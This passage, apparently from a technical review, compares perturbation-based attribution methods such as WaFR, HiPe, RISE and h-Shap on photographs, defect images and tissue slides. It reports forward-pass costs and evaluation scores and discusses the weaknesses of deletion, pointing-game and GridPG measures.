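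Danese and colleagues measured this weakness using eight trained models on scenes with two or four copies of the target. WaFR, h-Shap, occlusion and RISE each recovered between 29% and 70% of the copies. On slides with several separate tumours, the top 5% of WaFR's patches reached only about half of the tumours.

In theory, h-Shap should find every copy, because it tests each quadrant with the others hidden. It may have missed some because of the relative threshold, which Danese and colleagues set at the 70th percentile. They list 64 passes for h-Shap on images of this size. This is enough for only four splits, which would fit a search that follows a single region at each level.

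A target on the corner of four squares causes less trouble. Danese and colleagues moved a target in steps from a position aligned with the grid to one centred on such a corner. WaFR found it every time, with 201 to 270 passes, although the ranking around it was less precise at some positions:

| Shift, as a share of the target's width | AUROC, WaFR | AUROC, h-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (aligned) | 1.000 | 0.885 |
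| 1/8 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| 1/4 | 0.900 | 0.693 |
| 1/2 (centred on the corner) | 0.995 | 0.522 |

Hiding a quarter of the target evidently changed the models' output enough for WaFR to continue. h-Shap also has to test each quarter on its own, and a quarter may be too little for a model to recognise.

Scattered evidence mainly increases the number of passes WaFR needs. On tissue images of 8,192 by 8,192 pixels, the average number of squares that WaFR split rose from 3.3 at the first level to 27.4 at the finest. Across all the tissue and product images, the longest search took 1,857 passes, just below the limit of 1,921. When too few passes remain to split all the selected squares, WaFR splits those with the largest changes in score and leaves the others unsplit.

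## Whether the faster maps are as good

Most comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own method, each with their own models, images and settings. In the widest test under common conditions, Danese and colleagues compared their own method, WaFR, with 12 other perturbation methods, using the official implementations and recommended settings. The study is a recent preprint, and they tuned two of WaFR's settings on ResNet-50, one of the models in the test, although on different images. The test leaves out RExL, FEX and PhaseWin, and includes HiPe only for large images.

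### Ordinary photographs

These results are for 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The last column comes from a separate test, GridPG, which joins four photographs of different classes into one image. The test measures how much of the positive part of a class's map lies on the photograph of that class.

| Map | Passes, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | GridPG share |
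|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 0.152 | 0.352 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| Centre blob | 0 | 0.194 | 0.576 | 0.169 | 0.250 |
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.192 | 0.655 | 0.107 | 0.655 |
| h-Shap | 64 | 0.332 | 0.513 | 0.267 | 0.797 |
| ShapBPT | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.096 | 0.844 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,002 | 0.142 | 0.645 | 0.117 | 0.846 |
| WaFR | 1,024 | 0.069 | 0.717 | 0.049 | 0.905 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.109 | 0.674 | 0.100 | 0.787 |
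| LiMA | 1,766 | 0.141 | 0.675 | 0.115 | 0.386 |
| Sobol | 3,936 | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0.686 |
| PartitionSHAP | 5,000 | 0.066 | 0.734 | 0.051 | 0.748 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.130 | 0.736 | 0.115 | 0.280 |

On ResNet-50, WaFR comes within 0.02 of RISE on insertion with an eighth of the passes, and its deletion score is about half of RISE's. PartitionSHAP nearly matches RISE on insertion and has the lowest deletion score, but it still needs 5,000 passes. Maps made with about 50 passes are much worse, though plain occlusion still has a higher insertion score than KernelSHAP, which used 20 times as many passes.

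The WaFR row gives little evidence about searching from large regions to small ones, because at this image size WaFR skips the search and uses only its regression. Danese and colleagues tried the search on 100 other photographs of the same size. It needed 306 passes instead of 1,024, but the deletion score rose from 0.040 to 0.056 and the insertion score fell by roughly 0.03 to 0.07. On the GridPG images, which are twice as wide, the search did better than the regression. With ResNet-50, the search used 373 passes and put 89% of the map on the right photograph, compared with 80% for the regression.

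### Two maps that ignore the model

The maps in the first two rows of the table need no forward passes. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other is a blob that fades from the middle of the image towards the edges. Both are controls, because if a method does no better than they do, its forward passes have brought no measurable benefit.

The centre blob has an insertion score of 0.576, above h-Shap's 0.513. It also beats h-Shap on VGG16 and on two vision transformers. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so revealing the middle first shows the classifier the subject early. In the pointing game, the blob hits the object in 69% of 247 ImageNet photographs, compared with 85% for WaFR. An accuracy of 70% on such photographs is therefore no evidence that a map reflects the model. GridPG removes the blob's advantage, and the blob scores exactly at chance level.

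h-Shap does well on GridPG, so it evidently finds the right area. Its low insertion score probably comes from the form of its map, which gives all surviving pieces one value and everything else zero. Most of the pixels then have no meaningful order.

The random map shows a more serious problem with the deletion score. It contains no information about the image, yet on VGG16 it scores 0.090, better than every method except WaFR and PartitionSHAP. Removing pixels at random scatters small holes over the whole photograph and spoils edges and textures everywhere. When a map correctly marks the dog's head, the first pixels removed form one compact area and the rest of the photograph stays intact. A low deletion score can therefore reflect the pattern of the holes instead of the importance of the removed pixels.

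To reduce this effect, Danese and colleagues ran a second deletion test, ROAD, which fills the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, plus a little noise. On ResNet-50, WaFR scored 0.139, PartitionSHAP 0.148 and occlusion 0.266 (lower is again better). The top two methods, WaFR and PartitionSHAP, therefore swap places when the fill changes.

### Large images with equal budgets

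For larger images, Danese and colleagues gave each method about as many passes as WaFR used on the same artificial scenes. The table shows the pointing-game scores. The team published most of these scores as differences from WaFR's, so the values for the other methods are approximate.

| Image side (pixels) | WaFR's passes | HiPe's first-level windows | WaFR | HiPe | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
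| 512 | 175 | 64 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.346 |
| 1,024 | 191 | 81 | 0.996 | 0.546 | 0.819 | 0.422 |
| 2,048 | 220 | 100 | 0.996 | 0.499 | 0.733 | 0.469 |
| 4,096 | 224 | 121 | 0.995 | 0.306 | 0.512 | 0.463 |
| 8,192 | 195 | 144 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.489 |

HiPe is slightly better than WaFR at 512 pixels but almost useless at 8,192, mostly because of the limited budget of passes. By Cooper and colleagues' formula, HiPe starts an image of 8,192 pixels with a grid of 13 by 13 cells, which has 12² = 144 windows. That leaves about 50 passes in the budget. The second level uses 21 to 33 of them for one small target, so HiPe runs out of passes during the third level at the latest.

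After two levels, the finest cells are still 315 pixels wide. All pixels in the brightest cell have the same value, and the test picks one at random. A target 64 pixels wide fills 4% of such a cell, which is close to HiPe's score of 3.6%. The match is partly coincidence, since the targets ranged from 16 to 256 pixels. For 512-pixel images, three levels are feasible and produce cells 14 pixels wide, smaller than any target.

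Setting the budget to the amount WaFR uses suits WaFR, whose search begins with only 16 squares. Danese and colleagues therefore also ran HiPe with no cap on its budget, using real images: photographs of faulty products from the VisA and Real-IAD datasets, and sections of tissue slides.

| Images | Median passes, WaFR | Median passes, HiPe | Pointing game, WaFR | Pointing game, HiPe | AUROC, WaFR | AUROC, HiPe |
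|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | 208 | 586 | 0.660 | 0.456 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
| Real-IAD | 224 | 925 | 0.821 | 0.619 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| Tissue sections | 356 | 1,661 | 0.584 | 0.442 | 0.684 | 0.688 |

With enough passes, HiPe does about as well as WaFR on AUROC, but the highest point on its map falls on the defect or tumour less often. A likely reason is that HiPe adds the drops from large windows at full value, while WaFR gives them very little weight. The fill doesn't explain the difference, because WaFR stayed ahead in the pointing game when both methods used the same fill.

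### Whole tissue slides

The gap in computation is much larger on complete slides. HiPe finished 16 of 20 slides under a limit of 870,000 passes, with a median of 54,726. Without the limit, it finished all 20, the median rose to 88,997, and the longest run took almost 2.4 million. WaFR's median on these slides was 176, about 500 times lower than HiPe's without the limit.

Ten of the 20 slides contained tumours. On those, WaFR had an AUROC of 0.947 and HiPe 0.870. The highest-ranked patch was tumour on all ten slides for WaFR and on nine for HiPe. The difference in AUROC is not statistically significant with so few slides, and it depends heavily on two slides on which HiPe needed more than 1.6 million passes each. On the other eight, WaFR had an AUROC of 0.961 and HiPe 0.924.

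Danese and colleagues compared more methods on 45 tumour slides. Every method could hide only whole patches and used stored patch features.

| Method | Median passes | AUROC | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 50 | 0.624 | 0.12 |
| WaFR | 178 | 0.949 | 0.89 |
| PartitionSHAP | 500 | 0.736 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.815 | 0.19 |
| RISE | 4,096 | 0.784 | 0.18 |
| HSIC | 4,096 | 0.796 | 0.18 |
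| h-Shap | 24,151 | 0.917 | 0.02 |

The scores for h-Shap cover only the 31 slides it finished within 40,000 passes. PartitionSHAP is one of the two best methods on ordinary photographs but among the worst here, where the images were far larger and it had a tenth of the passes.

More passes do not guarantee a better map. On ten slides, using a second classifier, Danese and colleagues hid every patch in turn, which took a median of 18,299 passes. This gave an AUROC of 0.561, against 0.939 for WaFR with 200 passes. A tumour usually covers many patches, so hiding one barely changes the score. WaFR begins by hiding blocks large enough to cover much of the tumour at once.

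Users with access to the model's internals have better options on these slides. Grad-CAM located the tumours better than WaFR and had a lower deletion score. The second classifier combines its patches using attention weights, and those weights alone reached an AUROC of 0.995 after a single pass. But internal access doesn't always help. When Danese and colleagues explained an object detector on 20 aerial photographs, Grad-CAM had an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.975 for WaFR.

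### Images the model has never seen

The deletion score and the perturbation methods both involve running the classifier on photographs with parts removed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, argue that a fall in the score may therefore reflect how unusual the image looks rather than what is missing from it. In an experiment that indicates the size of this effect, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on photographs, half of which had one random patch blanked out, so that blank patches became familiar.

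| ResNet-50 | Accuracy, intact images | Accuracy, most damaging patch blanked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 76.1% | 41.9% | 34.2 points |
| After fine-tuning | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23.0 points |

Fine-tuning the model on masked inputs removed about a third of the damage caused by masking. Some of that improvement may have come from the model learning to make better use of what remains visible, rather than from masked inputs becoming familiar.

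An older remedy is to retrain the model on images with the top-ranked pixels already removed. This produces a different model for each method under test. It can also leak the answer, because a hole in the shape of a bird tells the classifier that there was a bird. Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems with a simpler score:

1. Fine-tune the model once, as described above.
2. Blank out each of 16 fixed patches in turn and record the drop in the class score.
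3. Add up the map's values in each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely.

The holes are in the same places for every image, so their shape reveals nothing about the class. But the test requires fine-tuning the model, which took about 7 hours for ResNet-50 and is impossible with a closed model. The test then applies to the fine-tuned version.

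The score also favours occlusion, which would get a perfect 1 with the same patches and fill because it performs the same measurement. In the photograph where either of two dogs is enough, a map would gain nothing by correctly marking both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores combinations of patches. Their benchmark covers 23 attribution methods, but RISE is the only perturbation method, so the benchmark cannot rank the faster searches.

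The choice of fill for deleted pixels can reverse a ranking. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested four classifiers on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. They explained a small vision transformer through its attention weights and the other three models with Grad-CAM. When they set deleted pixels to zero, the transformer had a deletion score of 0.211 and the others scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they used a blur instead, the order reversed.

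RISE scored about 0.1 on all four classifiers with the zero fill, better than any of the methods that read the model's internals. This counts in favour of black-box methods, but RISE in its usual form also sets hidden pixels to zero, and that similarity to the test may have improved its score.

### Comparing a map with what people marked

The pointing game avoids unnatural images but assumes that the model uses the object people have outlined. Cooper and colleagues report pointing-game results for HiPe but call the measure flawed for this reason. For example, a classifier may recognise a fridge partly from the microwave next to it, but a map that correctly has its highest point on the microwave is scored as a miss.

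Artificial scenes largely solve this problem, because their designers know what the evidence is. However, a checkerboard on a textured background is much simpler than a dog or a tumour.

The rules of the pointing game also differ between studies. The original version accepts a point up to 15 pixels from the object. Danese and colleagues dropped this tolerance because its size relative to the image changes with resolution. They also break ties at random, because a completely uniform map would score 100% if any tied pixel on the object counted as a hit. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those published by Cooper and colleagues or Petsiuk and colleagues.

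Measures based on the share of the map inside an object have a different weakness, because they depend on the value a method gives irrelevant regions. RISE gives them a value near the average score, so its map is positive almost everywhere and it scores only 0.280 on GridPG, hardly more than chance. On VisA, 2% of RISE's map lies on the defect, compared with 65% for WaFR. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in every map, the shares were 59% and 66%. WaFR was still ahead, but most of the original gap came from the positive values RISE gives irrelevant regions.

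### Methods that optimise their own test

Greedy search chooses regions using nearly the same quantity that the insertion score measures, and Agarwal and colleagues train RExL on nearly the deletion score. Either method can therefore do well on its own measure without explaining the model better. RExL's weak insertion scores, reported earlier, are one sign of this.

The LiMA results from Danese and colleagues are a rare check of greedy search by people who did not invent it. On ResNet-50, LiMA's insertion score was 0.675, level with HSIC and below RISE. Plain greedy search had been far ahead of both in tests by Gu and colleagues, but that lead did not carry over to a different model and a finer test. Gu and colleagues used CLIP and revealed whole regions, which are the units that greedy search ranks, while Danese and colleagues revealed 1% of the pixels at a time. LiMA also adds other terms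 to the greedy objective.

WaFR benefits from the same effect. μFidelity, one of the study's measures, hides random sets of patches and correlates the resulting drops in score with the sum of those patches' values in the map. At 224 pixels, WaFR builds its map by fitting patch weights to the scores of randomly masked images, which is almost the same task. This helps explain why it has the best μFidelity on ResNet-50, 0.537 against 0.494 for PartitionSHAP and 0.382 for RISE. Its lead on GridPG is more informative because the regression does not optimise that measure, although the GridPG share also depends on where WaFR sets the map's zero point.

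### Why speed-ups cannot be chained

Cooper and colleagues found HiPe 25 times faster than RISE on VOC photographs with ResNet-50. Agarwal and colleagues found RExL 5.5 times faster than RISE on the same dataset and type of model. RISE took 23.6 seconds per map in one study and 8.4 in the other, so the two ratios can't be used to compare HiPe directly with RExL.

| Way of comparing HiPe with RExL | HiPe | RExL | Apparent result |
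|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over RISE | 25 times | 5.5 times | HiPe 4.5 times faster |
| Seconds per map | 0.95 | 1.53 | HiPe 1.6 times faster |
| Forward passes per map | about 300 | 50 | RExL needs a sixth as many |

Cooper and colleagues used an RTX 2060 graphics card and the TorchRay library, while Agarwal and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti and the official RISE program. Neither study timed both HiPe and RExL, so it remains unclear which is faster.

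Implementation can affect running time more than the number of passes does. On an artificial scene of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, Danese and colleagues measured 136 seconds for RISE with 4,096 passes and 4.2 seconds for Sobol attribution with 3,936, on the same type of graphics processor. The base model was a small network, so nearly all of RISE's time must have gone to work other than running the model, probably generating and handling thousands of large masks.

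Their timings on tissue slides vary even more, depending on which methods may reuse stored patch features:

| Set-up | RISE, 4,096 masks | WaFR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WaFR uses stored features | 10.7 hours | 6.3 s | about 6,100 |
| Neither uses stored features | 4.4 hours | 16 minutes | about 17 |
| Both use stored features | 4.7 s | 1.1 s | about 4.5 |

The three rows come from different sets of slides, and the RISE times without stored features are projected from shorter runs, but neither difference is nearly large enough to explain the range. The last row is the fairest comparison for a user who can store the features, which requires access to the part of the model that computes them. The middle row applies to a user with strict black-box access. Most of the ratio of 6,100 therefore comes from the stored features rather than from WaFR's search method.
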